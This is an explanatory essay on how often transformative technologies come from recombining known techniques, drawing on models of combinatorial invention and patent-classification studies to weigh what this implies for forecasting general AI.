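# How often transformative technologies arise from recombining known techniques, and what this implies for general AI

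## What recombination, breakthrough and base rate mean

In the study of technology, recombination means joining known components in a new way. A component is any technique, device or material that an invention uses. In *The structure of invention* (2007), the economist W. Brian Arthur traces the view that most inventions arise this way from Thurston in 1889 and Joseph Schumpeter in 1911 to several American writers of the 1920s and 1930s, who rejected the idea that novelty comes from the genius of great men. People usually contrast recombination with "breakthrough", a word they use loosely, sometimes for an invention based on a new idea and sometimes for any sudden jump in performance.

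A transformative technology changes how a large part of an economy or society works. Most inventions change little outside their own trade, and transformative technologies may not have come about in the same way as other inventions. This matters especially to forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI), who want to know whether general AI will come from existing methods.

General AI here means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. The usual term is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) requires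 the ability to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those forecasts are old now, but the gap between them came from the wording. All these definitions describe what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues explicitly take no position on the mechanism inside, so a system could meet their standard by any route.

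The route to general AI affects how well its timing can be forecast. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, a figure that multiplies together the gains from better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. If general AI needs only more of this computing power, a forecaster can extend the curve to estimate when there will be enough. If it needs an idea nobody has had, the curve is much less useful. Recombination is awkward to forecast because the parts already exist, so the result could come soon, but no curve shows when somebody will put them together.

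The route to general AI also matters for safety work. Alignment research aims at AI systems that try to do what people want, a definition close to the one the researcher Paul Christiano gave on the podcast AXRP (2021). A method that depends on how today's systems work might fail on a system that works differently, so beliefs about the route affect which methods deserve effort now.

### Neural networks and language models

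Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, or weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and over many examples the network picks up patterns in the data, without anyone writing the rules by hand. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run such a system.

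A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text, mainly by predicting what comes next. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which has an "attention" mechanism for picking out the most relevant parts of the input. Developers first pre-train a model on large and varied data, which takes weeks or months. They then post-train it, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Some models, known as reasoning systems, write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more compute each time someone uses them.

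### Four routes to a new technology

A technology can arrive by scaling, by recombination, through a new component or through a new principle.

Scaling makes an existing design larger, or gives it more resources, without changing its parts. Training the same kind of language model with ten times the compute is scaling. Refinement improves an invention while keeping the same combination of components, as when an engineer machines the same engine to finer tolerances. The two often occur together, because a much larger version of a design tends to need adjusting before it works.

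The polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, is a clear example of recombination. In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, Arthur breaks it down into techniques that already existed for isolating DNA, separating its strands, attaching primers (short starter pieces) and rebuilding double strands. Its inventor, Kary Mullis, said that "every step involved had been done already."

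James Watt added a new component, a separate condenser, to Thomas Newcomen's steam engine without changing its basic principle. Arthur so classes Watt's engine as an improvement rather than an invention, but admits that an improvement can matter more to the economy than a pure invention. A list of transformative technologies that included only radical inventions would therefore leave out Watt's engine.

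A principle is the natural effect or basic idea that makes an invention work. Nuclear weapons introduced a new principle because they release energy from fission, while earlier explosives released chemical energy. Origination here means creating a new component or using a new principle.

Whether a technology counts as new depends on the test used. Arthur counts a principle as new if it is new to the purpose in hand. By that test the turbojet was radically novel, because earlier aircraft had used piston engines and propellers. But Frank Whittle, one of its inventors, worked through ideas borrowed from other machines, including rockets and turbines that drove propellers, until he thought of replacing a piston engine with a turbine. Under a stricter test, a principle is new only if it was not already available anywhere, for any purpose, so the turbojet counts as recombination. The stricter test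 suits forecasting better, because a forecaster can at least try to list the principles that are available, but cannot list those nobody has discovered.

Whether a technology still needs a new principle also depends on the starting date. In 1930, the atomic bomb did. Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction by 1933, and by the end of that decade many groups of physicists knew it could be a powerful source of energy. By 1940, the bomb needed new components and a great deal of engineering. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it, had to solve hard subproblems such as separating two nearly identical forms of uranium.

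### Parts, suddenness and cost

Arguments about breakthroughs often conflate three questions: where the technology's parts came from, how suddenly its performance improved, and how much money and scale it needed. A technology built from known parts, for example, can still improve suddenly or need a lot of money and scale.

Take the SS *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel. It weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts it roughly 400 years ahead of the earlier trend in ship size, so the gain was extremely sudden, and yet the route was scaling. (The figure is soft. Grace had to use British warships as a stand-in for all large ships, and if their size was growing along an accelerating curve, the lead shrinks to between 11 and 13 years.)

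Penicillin rested on a newly harnessed effect rather than on scaling. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a substance in a mould stopped bacteria from growing, and he saw a use for the effect where earlier observers had not. A usable drug took another 13 years. Yet when the research group AI Impacts examined deaths from syphilis in the United States, it found no jump larger than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. This covers only one disease in one country, and a jump might show up in some other measure.

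A large budget is weak evidence about whether a technology came from a breakthrough or from recombining known techniques. Nuclear weapons and medical X-rays both depended on a new physical effect. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, by Grace's figure, whereas Wilhelm Röntgen found X-rays by accident in 1895 and within two months was circulating a picture of the bones in his wife's hand. Genewein and colleagues put the growth of investment in AI hardware at about 2.5 times a year over the past decade, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the money is going into larger versions of known designs or into the search for different ones.

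### The problem of grain

The hardest part of counting recombinations is deciding how much detail to use in describing an invention, because almost any invention counts as new when described broadly and as a combination of known parts when described in enough detail.

Whether a technology counts as a new component or a recombination depends on the layer being examined, because technologies are built from other technologies. A jet engine contains a compressor, which contains a system for setting the angle of its vanes. Arthur says such hierarchies can be up to five or six layers deep, with every part a technology in its own right. The cavity magnetron, a tube that produced high-powered microwaves for British radar, was a new component to someone building a radar set, but it was also a recombination, because its designers had combined the high power of an older magnetron with the resonant cavities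 of a different tube, the klystron.

The incandescent light bulb illustrates the problem. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) describes the light bulb as involving electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb. The table gives four descriptions of the light bulb and the route each suggests.

| How one describes the bulb | Route it suggests |
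|---|---|
| A lamp that runs on electricity, where other lamps burn fuel | New principle |
| Electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb | Recombination, if all four were available |
| The same four parts, with a filament that lasts far longer than any before it | New component |
| Glass, gas, wire and filament material, plus known ways of working each | Recombination |

Two people could agree on every fact about the bulb and still put it in different rows. The line between refinement and recombination also depends on how the parts are described. Suppose a manufacturer swaps one inert gas for another. The swap is a refinement if the part is listed as "an inert gas", because the combination has not changed, but it makes the bulb a new combination if the specific gas is listed.

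The level of detail at which we describe a technology also affects how much weight to give the strongest claims for recombination. Arthur holds that new technologies always arise from existing ones, even in the apparent counterexample of penicillin, because turning Fleming's mould into a therapy required known biochemical processes to isolate, purify and produce the active substance. Arthur concedes that which of the many processes count as parents is "to some degree a matter of taste." The claim is true because people can only build things with the tools they have, so it would also hold for a technology that rested on a wholly unexpected discovery. Elsewhere, in *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) distinguishes recombining existing building blocks from occasionally capturing a newly discovered phenomenon, which is the process for forecasters to watch.

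One way to limit the argument over how finely to divide inventions into parts is to use a classification made by someone else. American patent examiners label what is new in each patent with technology codes, about 161,000 of them in 474 broad classes, and Youn and colleagues used these codes to count new parts and new combinations. The advantage is that the examiners had no stake in any theory of invention, but researchers must still choose whether to count codes or classes. The patent on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources, carries 24 codes, 20 of them in a single class, so it combines 24 things by one count and at most five by the other. The codes also leave out any parts of an invention that don't bear on the patent's novelty.

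Where no official labels exist, a sensible level of detail is the one practitioners used. Arthur observes that inventors think in "functionalities", meaning operations they can already count on, such as smoothing an electrical signal with a capacitor. By that standard, the bulb was a recombination if its builders could already obtain a good enough filament, and it needed a new component if somebody first had to create one. This test excludes the top and bottom rows of the table, because neither describes the bulb in terms of parts its builders would have used. Some cases will still be borderline, including many in AI. For example, a reasoning system looks like a new kind of machine when described by what it does, but like a language model with further training and more compute at the time of use when described by its parts.

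### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. Forecasters use it as a starting estimate. The reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster treats as comparable. Grace, for instance, examined 37 technological trends for sudden jumps to reason about how likely abrupt progress in AI is.

Several reference classes could supply a base rate for general AI, but none fits well. The class of all patented inventions is very large, but Youn and colleagues state explicitly that their counts don't measure which inventions mattered to society. Transformative technologies are more relevant, but there are few of them, and somebody has to decide which ones to include and how finely to describe each. Past advances within AI are closest in subject, but they are recent and build on one another, and an advance that improved a language model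 may not resemble whatever step completes general AI.

The base rate of recombination depends on how finely technologies are described. If the description is so fine that every past technology counts as a recombination, the base rate is 100 per cent, whether or not general AI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. A base rate can inform a forecast only if at least some of the past cases could have counted as something other than recombination.

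## Theoretical models of invention by combination

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1911 that economies develop when entrepreneurs carry out "new combinations" of materials and forces already available. He included new markets and new ways of organising a firm as well as new machines. Later writers turned the idea into formal models, which can be used to work out whether invention would keep going, speed up or run out if inventors only ever combined what already exists.

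### Pairing ideas until testing becomes the limit

The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to a plant-breeding station that crosses existing varieties to get new ones. In his model, researchers pair existing ideas, and a few of the pairs prove useful. Each useful pair then becomes a new idea that can be paired with others.

A stock of A ideas contains A(A − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the stock roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas and in which one pair in a hundred is useful. The table follows that example, rounding down each time.

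| Round | Ideas in stock | Pairs not yet tested | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

The stock grows by 40 or 50 per cent a round at first, and then more than ninefold between rounds 6 and 7. But testing pairs costs money. If each test costs $1 million, the entire output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. That is enough for every untested pair up to round 6, but only about a seventh of those in round 7.

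After that point, extra pairs make no difference. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate Weitzman's algebra in a way that shows why. Suppose a research budget of R is split equally among H new pairs, so that each receives R/H. When H is very large, each pair receives almost nothing, and for such small sums the chance of success is roughly proportional to the spending, or c × R/H, where c is a constant. The expected number of useful ideas is then H × c × R/H, which simplifies to c × R. Doubling the budget would therefore double the number of useful ideas, but adding more pairs would not change it. Useful ideas raise output, higher output pays for more research, and the economy settles into growth at a steady percentage rate.

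Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth lies less in generating ideas than in processing them into usable form. But the steady growth rate depends on c staying constant. If ideas become harder to combine as they grow more elaborate, growth can stop, and if they become easier to combine, growth can keep accelerating. Tsur and Zemel also let society choose its research budget, and found that an economy that starts with too little capital may stagnate despite having plenty of untried combinations, because research is never worth the expense.

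Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) explain the Industrial Revolution as the sudden explosion that follows a slow start in combinatorial growth. In their model, people have combined and modified goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and a takeoff was certain eventually. The model doesn't explain why the takeoff came when and where it did. A single takeoff is also weak evidence for the model, because many other explanations fit it.

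### Building circuits out of simpler circuits

In the worked example, every pair has the same chance of being useful. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, instead simulated the invention of logic circuits, which have definite functions, so a computer could check which ones worked. The only starting component was the NAND gate, whose output is false only when both its inputs are true.

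At each step the program picked up to 12 existing components, wired some of them together at random and compared the results with a list of needs, such as adding two numbers or testing whether they were equal. If a circuit met a need better than any earlier one, or did the same job more efficiently, the program kept it for use as a component in later steps. A circuit could be kept even if it met a need only partly. In one run the program kept a circuit that got the two higher digits of a sum right and the lowest digit wrong, and later built a correct adder by attaching parts that fixed the error.

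In some runs, the basic version produced circuits as complex as a 4-bit adder, which adds two four-digit binary numbers, within 250,000 steps. Arthur and Polak then cut the list of needs to those they thought would help in building adders, and an 8-bit adder appeared within 64,000 steps. With the longer list, some runs took over 675,000 steps to reach a 4-bit adder. Arthur's later account for general readers, *An Experiment in Evolution*, reports the 8-bit adder without mentioning the shorter list. Random wiring alone would have had almost no chance of producing an 8-bit adder, because the number of possible functions with the same inputs and outputs has more than 177,000 digits, and only one of those functions adds correctly.

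The program's success depended on the intermediate needs. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder, a circuit that adds three single binary digits, from the shorter list, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. It still had all the NAND gates it could use, but without that goal it did not build and keep the right intermediate circuits. Arthur suggests that radar, likewise, might not have developed without radio and the demand for radio communication. A forecaster who knows that all the parts of a technology exist should therefore also ask whether there are useful things to build on the way to it.

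Progress in the simulation came in bursts, with long stretches of little change until a key circuit appeared and several others quickly followed. Progress also depended on regularity in the goals, since a large adder repeats the pattern of a small one. When Arthur and Polak set random tables of inputs and outputs as goals, the program often failed to reach them, and circuits for random tables were also less useful for building later ones.

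The experiment has a more basic limit as evidence about transformative technologies. Engineers can build any logic function from NAND gates, so the program began with the only component it would ever need, and no goal on the list could have required a new principle.

### The best of a growing number of recipes

Counting useful ideas misses how much better one is than another. People valued the light bulb because it was better than the candle, not because it gave them a second source of light. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2021) therefore gives every possible combination, or "recipe", a productivity drawn at random, and assumes that the economy uses only the best recipe found so far. Most recipes are bad, and Jones reports that the economist George Akerlof compared them to "chicken ice cream."

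Suppose the productivities follow an exponential distribution, in which a share e⁻ˣ of recipes have a productivity above x. Among K recipes, the expected number with a productivity above x is K × e⁻ˣ. The best recipe should lie roughly where this number falls to one, because a recipe much better than that is unlikely. Setting K × e⁻ˣ = 1 gives x = log K, using natural logarithms. Jones proves a more general result for continuous distributions. If K is multiplied by the share of possible draws that would beat the current best, the average of this product approaches one as K grows.

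A logarithm grows very slowly, so if the number of recipes researchers tried rose by a fixed percentage each year, the best productivity would rise by only a fixed amount each year, and its percentage growth would fall towards zero. Combination offsets this because N ingredients, each of which can be included or left out, make 2ᴺ possible recipes. The logarithm of 2ᴺ is N × log 2, or about 0.69 × N, so the best productivity grows in proportion to the number of ingredients.

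| Ingredients (N) | Possible recipes (2ᴺ) | Approximate best productivity (log 2ᴺ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 13.9 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 27.7 |

(The average best is about 0.6 higher in every row, a gap that matters less as N grows.) Doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes but only doubles the productivity of the best one. If the number of ingredients researchers have examined grows by 2 per cent a year, so does productivity, and if that number stops growing, productivity does too. Growth in the model requires a continual supply of new ingredients, but earlier recipes can serve as ingredients, so it does not require newly discovered natural effects.

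The result depends on the distribution. With a normal distribution, productivity grows at half the rate of the ingredients. With a lognormal distribution, which has a fatter tail of very good recipes, growth keeps accelerating. With the thinner-tailed Gompertz distribution, productivity rises by only a fixed amount each year. Nobody can observe the distribution of all possible recipes, so Jones tests the model indirectly. In an earlier model by Samuel Kortum, which has a fat tail, a constant flow of record-breaking ideas is enough for steady growth because each record is a large improvement. In Jones's model the typical record is a small improvement, so steady growth needs more and more of them. American patents increased between 1950 and 1990 in 121 of the 129 technology classes that Jones examined. This favours Jones's model if a patent represented roughly the same amount of invention throughout,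 which Jones acknowledges may not be the case.

### Whether anyone can test that many combinations

Weitzman's and Jones's models both produce steady growth, but they treat the cost of testing differently. In Weitzman's model, researchers run out of money to test pairs. In Jones's, they evaluate every recipe, and going from 40 ingredients to 41 adds 1.1 trillion recipes. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that growth in Jones's model would slow if each evaluation used real resources, because research budgets cannot keep pace with the number of recipes, which is 2ᴺ for N ingredients.

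Jones replies that people can discard bad recipes quickly, much as chess grandmasters find strong moves without checking every possibility. But the model treats each recipe's productivity as independent of the others. A grandmaster can skip a move because similar moves have failed before, whereas if productivities are independent, one recipe's failure is no evidence about another. Jones expects the results to hold even if recipes are somewhat correlated, but leaves the question to later work.

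Cunningham argues in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay on AI and innovation, that when the outcomes of trials are independent, intelligence helps a researcher only to remember what has already been tried. When outcomes have an underlying structure, as in protein folding, a good predictor can learn from past trials and avoid many useless ones. Arthur and Polak's adders had such structure. How much AI could relieve Weitzman's bottleneck therefore depends on the field, and it would help least where only a physical test can show whether a combination works.

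Some historical evidence suggests that the capacity to search matters. In *Inventing Modern Invention*, Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024) studied about 1.6 million American patents and found that radically new combinations of technologies increased sharply in the 1920s, when teams of engineers began to replace craftsmen. Corporate research laboratories produced a disproportionate share of these combinations. Putting specialists from different fields in one team may have made distant technologies easier to combine, but the laboratories may also have chosen problems that suited such combinations.

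*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models how firms choose the distance between the ideas they combine when AI takes over part of the search. Distant ideas are less likely to work together but earn more when they do. AI improves the odds, but it also helps rivals, so a successful firm has less time to profit before one overtakes it. In the model, as AI takes on more research tasks, firms first attempt more distant combinations, then less distant ones. With full automation, they stop attempting distant combinations altogether.

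That last result comes almost directly from an assumption. The formula for AI's usefulness in research multiplies by the share of tasks left to humans, so the usefulness is zero whenever that share is zero. Bazzichi and colleagues defend the formula with evidence that AI can draw researchers towards well-explored fields and towards the same ideas as one another. This evidence could justify some penalty for heavy automation, but it is far from showing that fully automated research could not combine distant ideas at all.

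### How new components enter

None of these models includes a step where someone discovers something new about nature. In Weitzman's model, every idea derives from the starting stock, and every circuit in the simulation is built up from the NAND gate. Jones's model counts ingredients without specifying where they came from.

Arthur argues in *The Nature of Technology* that every technology ultimately relies on some natural effect, and that a new component arises when somebody harnesses an effect for a purpose. The inventor may start with a need that existing methods don't meet and look for an effect that would, or start with an effect and look for a use. Arthur's *Where Darwin doesn't fit* contrasts satellite navigation with radar. Satellite navigation combines satellites, atomic clocks, radio receivers and computer chips, all of which engineers already had. Radar used existing transmitters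 and receivers, but it also harnessed the reflection of radio waves by metal objects.

Inventors can recombine a new component many times. Engineers put the triode, an early vacuum tube, into an amplifier circuit in 1912. The amplifier led to the oscillator, which produces steady waves, and the two helped make radio broadcasting possible. Arthur notes that the triode could also act as a switch, and engineers wired such switches into the logic circuits of early computers. A count of inventions will therefore include far more recombinations than new components, even when all the recombinations depend on those components.

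Arthur counts radar, like penicillin, as a combination of existing technologies, but no arrangement of transmitters and receivers would have produced radar if metal did not reflect radio waves. *An -ology of technology*, a review of Arthur's book in Issues in Science and Technology, asks whether anyone had seriously doubted that technologies come from other technologies and natural phenomena, and what the theory allows us to predict.

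The models show that recombination could sustain growth by itself, given the right assumptions about testing costs and the distribution of good ideas. They don't measure how often it produced the technologies that mattered most. Productivity in Jones's model depends on how many ingredients researchers have examined, whatever their origin, so the growth curve would be the same whether one new ingredient in ten or one in ten thousand relied on a newly harnessed effect. The model also doesn't distinguish the ingredients that changed a society from the rest.

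## Counting new parts and new combinations in patents

The theoretical models leave open how often inventors use a new component and how often they only combine known ones. Patent records can help answer this. The American record goes back to 1790, but the reliability of counts based on its technology codes depends on how the codes are created and assigned.

### How a patent gets its codes

A patent's claims define what the inventor can stop others from doing. The patent office classifies the claims so that examiners can search earlier patents and check whether an application is new. Each classification code consists of a class for the broad area and a subclass for something more specific within it. In code 505/160, for example, 505 stands for superconductor technology and 160 for its use in measuring or testing above 30 kelvin. Every patent has one mandatory code, which corresponds to its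 most important claim, and may have any number of others.

Youn and colleagues say that patent examiners choose the codes, whereas Hartog and colleagues say that outside contractors do. Either way, inventors don't choose the codes, so they can't make a patent look original by picking an unusual set.

When the existing codes no longer fit, the office can create a new one. Lafond and Kim (2017) explain in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system* that some subclasses began as informal collections that examiners kept for their own use. Once a new code is official, the office goes back through older patents and moves those that belong under it, so that people searching for earlier inventions can find them all under current codes. The class for artificial intelligence dates from 1998, but the oldest patent Lafond and Kim found in it is from 1963. It covers an "adaptive neuron",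 and the office originally filed it under electrical communications.

Because of reclassification, the same definitions apply to a patent from 1880 and one from 1980. Each code is also dated from the oldest patent that fits it, which may be decades before anyone saw a need for the category.

### A worked example with five patents

Youn and colleagues explain their counting method with five imaginary patents, using letters for codes. The table follows their example and marks what is new at each step.

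| Patent | Year | Codes | Codes not seen before | New combination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | A | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | A, B | B | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | A, B | None | No |
| 4 | 2 | C, D, E | C, D, E | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | E | None | Yes |

The five patents contain five codes and four distinct combinations (A, AB, CDE and E), or 0.8 new combinations per patent. None of the patents joins known codes in a new way, so this figure does not mean that 80 per cent of them are recombinations. Patents 1, 2 and 4 all introduce new codes. Patent 5 uses only E, a known code, and counts as a new "combination" only because no earlier patent had used E alone.

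### The record from 1790 to 2010

Youn and colleagues found a ratio of about 0.6 for real patents granted between 1790 and 2010. Roughly six in ten patents had a set of codes that no earlier patent had carried, and the other four repeated an earlier set exactly. About 77 per cent of all patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one, but this share had fallen to about 12 per cent by the end of the period.

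Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations grew together. After that, new codes became much rarer while new combinations kept pace with patents. Youn and colleagues report that about 150,000 of the roughly 161,000 codes had appeared by the late nineteenth century.

The five-patent example shows why 0.6 is not the share of pure recombination, but the totals limit the error. Each code can be new only once, so at most 161,000 patents can have introduced one, and at most 161,000 of the "combinations" can consist of a single code. Lafond and Kim mention that patent numbers had reached 7,818,817 by October 2010, so these two groups together make up no more than about 4 per cent of patents. If we take the codes at face value, at least about 56 per cent of American patents joined known components in a new way.

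By the same arithmetic, at most about 2 per cent of patents over the whole period can have introduced a new code. Since the late nineteenth century there have been only about 11,000 new codes and more than 7 million patents, so fewer than one patent in 500 can have introduced one. That is surprisingly low for a period that included antibiotics, nuclear reactors and computers, which is a good reason to ask what the codes miss.

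Inventors show no sign of running out of combinations. The 161,000 codes make about 13 billion pairs, before counting larger sets, and inventors had used fewer than 5 million combinations of any size. They don't choose at random, since they repeat an earlier set four times in ten and random choices would almost never do so. Old components also stay in use, with 89 per cent of all codes appearing on at least one patent applied for since 2000.

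### Separating origination from recombination

Strumsky and Lobo (2015), in *Identifying the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention*, did separate the two. They sorted patents into four categories based on how new each patent's component technologies are. The categories go back to a working paper by Leeuw, Lobo and Strumsky. The table applies the idea to the five imaginary patents.

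| Codes on the patent | Combination | Source of novelty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new | New | Origination | Patents 1 and 4 |
| Some new, some known | New | New component joined to known ones | Patent 2 |
| All known | New | Recombination | None |
| All known | Already used | Refinement | Patent 3 |

(Patent 5 only reuses a known code, so it fits best with the refinements.)

Strumsky and Lobo conclude that invention has been mainly combinatorial, with rare cases of origination. The second row also matters to forecasters, because a patent that joins one new component to several known ones still depended on something that was not available before. At most 2 per cent of patents introduced any new code, and this ceiling covers both rows, so by this measure new components are rare even in combination with known ones.

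Strumsky and Lobo also found that the reuse of existing technologies had been rising steadily and had recently overtaken recombination as the source of most new inventions. This is hard to reconcile with the constant 60 per cent of new combinations, which Strumsky and Lobo also helped to report. The two findings may use different definitions of "new". A patent with codes A, B and C has a new set if no earlier patent carried exactly those three, but a stricter test would count it as reuse if inventors had already paired A with B, B with C and A with C.

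Matching whole sets can also overstate novelty. Hartog and colleagues, who use the same rule, give the example of a patent coded for wood turning and tool driving. It counts as a new combination even if an earlier patent listed both codes along with coopering, so an invention can count as new because it has fewer parts. And the more codes a patent carries, the less likely an earlier patent is to have exactly the same set. The average number of codes per patent has grown over two centuries, which raises the estimate of recombination whether or not inventors have become more adventurous.

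### What the classification hides

The sharp slowdown after 1870 comes partly from reclassification. Lafond and Kim used old manuals and reports to count the main classes that existed at different dates, and found that the number rose steadily, by about 2.4 a year. When they instead applied the 2015 classes to old patents, as Youn and colleagues had done with the more detailed codes, most classes seemed to start in the nineteenth century and few appeared later.

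However, new classes became rarer relative to patents even in the historical record, so the archives don't strengthen the case for origination. Lafond and Kim's estimate implies that each doubling in the total number of patents came with only about 30 per cent more classes. They counted only main classes, so this result may not hold for the detailed codes.

Recent components pose a different problem, because the office may not have given them a code yet. The office created the artificial intelligence class 35 years after the oldest patent in it. It created the nanotechnology class in 2004, and the oldest patent in that class is from 1975. (Other researchers date the first nanotechnology patent to 1978 or 1986, so these dates are uncertain.) Subclasses can appear faster than main classes, but the data end in 2010, so some components from the 1980s onwards probably had no code of their own.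 This makes origination look rarer in recent decades than it was, and makes patents that used the uncoded components look like recombinations or refinements.

The way the office defines its codes also hides some new principles. In the nineteenth century it mostly grouped inventions by trade, so a beer cooler and a milk cooler went into different classes. Around 1900 it began to group them by function, and both would now come under "Heat exchange". One subclass for dispensing liquids contains a water pistol and a holy water dispenser. A device that does an old job using a newly discovered effect can therefore end up under an old heading. Subclasses that describe an invention's structure would catch some of these cases, but probably not all, so grouping by function makes origination look rarer than it was.

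Other biases inflate the count of new components. The patent office has often created classes for administrative reasons. In 1868 it went from 22 classes to 36, partly to divide work evenly among examiners, and much later it broke up a huge class for organic chemistry because parts of it had become too hard to search. When the office splits a code for convenience, the count can include a new component that isn't one. Early patents also exaggerate origination, because inventors rushed to patent technologies that already existed, and the first patent on each looked like a new technology. This makes the later slowdown look steeper than it was.

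Patent counts also understate recombination at the level of whole systems. Under patent law, a patent may cover only one invention, made up of a few closely related technologies, so nobody can patent an aeroplane as a whole. The Wright brothers' 1906 patent, for example, covers a method of controlling a flying machine's direction and altitude. Joining wings, engine, propeller and controls into a working aircraft was a large recombination, but it appears in the record only as separate patents on the pieces. This may be the most serious gap in the counts for studying transformative technologies, because many of them are whole systems.

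Many discoveries and inventions are also never patented. An applicant has to show that a device or process is new and works, but does not have to explain any natural phenomenon. Scientists may publish a newly discovered effect without patenting anything, and the first patent to use it may look like a combination of ordinary parts, so patent records understate origination. Leaving out unpatented software could bias the estimate in either direction. It hides recombination, because programmers constantly combine existing routines without patenting the result, but it may also hide new components, such as freely published algorithms.

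### Counting words instead of codes

Patent text provides a rough check. In *Natural language processing to identify the creation and impact of new technologies*, Arts, Hou and Gomez (2020) argue that patent codes are usually too broad to pick out new technologies such as the polymerase chain reaction or the lithium-ion battery. They searched about 5.6 million American patents filed between 1980 and early 2018 for words that no earlier patent in their data had used. Examples include "stereolithography", a method of 3D printing, and "finfet", a type of transistor. About 10 per cent of patents introduced at least one new word, and 80 per cent at least one new pair of words.

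Neither percentage directly measures a share of inventions. The average patent contains 61 distinct keywords, which make 1,830 pairs, so a patent can easily include a new pair without combining technologies in any interesting way. A new word may be only a new name for something old, and at least half of the new words appeared in at most two later patents. The 10 per cent therefore probably overestimates origination, while the figure from the codes probably underestimates it. The two figures are far apart, but even the higher one implies that nine patents in ten have no new component.

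A missing code isn't always a mistake, since the polymerase chain reaction was a recombination when it first appeared. The problem arises later, when other inventors use the reaction as a component and the codes don't record it.

### Industrial laboratories and distant combinations

Hartog and colleagues looked for combinations of whole classes, which join more distant technologies than combinations of detailed codes do. Between 1856 and 1945, only 5.4 per cent of patents combined classes that no earlier patent had combined. This figure is lower than Youn and colleagues' 60 per cent largely because the two studies classified technologies at different levels of detail, a problem that also affected the light bulb example.

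New combinations declined in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, then rose from the 1920s until about 1950. The rise occurred in all six of the broad technological fields examined. Teams in firms with research laboratories were 3.3 percentage points more likely to produce a new combination of classes than lone inventors who were neither engineers nor attached to a firm. Teams outside firms did no better than those lone inventors, so teamwork alone doesn't explain the difference.

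The pattern did not last. From the 1950s, new combinations of classes became less common, while new combinations of detailed codes kept rising until at least the 1980s. By the last quarter of the century, teams in firms were producing fewer distant combinations than teams outside them. Youn and colleagues' data show a similar rise and fall in combinations across classes. Before 1930, about half of all patents with several codes had all their codes in one class. That share fell to about 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War, then rose from around 1970 back to about half. This agreement makes the finding more credible, though both groups used the same classification and would share its faults.

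These swings also cast some doubt on the idea that inventors have produced new combinations at a constant rate for two centuries. Youn and colleagues plotted running totals, which can follow a nearly straight line even when the share varies a good deal from decade to decade.

### Cycles in AI patents

*A new empirical index to track the technological novelty of inventions* (Gao and Lazarova, 2024) compares each year's AI patent applications with those of the year before, using an international classification instead of the American one. For each year from 1982 to 2017, Gao and Lazarova linked technologies that appeared together on AI patents and divided the resulting network into eight clusters of closely linked technologies. Their index rises when technologies regroup into different clusters or when AI patents use a technology they had not used the year before.

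The core of the calculation is a sum of squares. Take a cluster of three technologies. If all three were in one cluster the year before, the sum is 1² = 1. If two were together and the third was in a different cluster, it is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. If two were together and the third was absent altogether, it is only (2/3)² = 4/9. The index divides by this sum, so the three cases contribute in proportion to 1, 1.8 and 2.25. (Gao and Lazarova also weight each cluster by its size and by how strongly its members are linked.)

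Gao and Lazarova found that novelty in AI patents rose and fell in cycles. Novelty in computing and pharmaceuticals did too, but at different times, which makes a common cause unlikely. On average, AI scored slightly lower on novelty than the other two fields. When they smoothed the figures over three years, higher novelty went with faster growth in the number of patents in AI, but with slower growth in pharmaceuticals.

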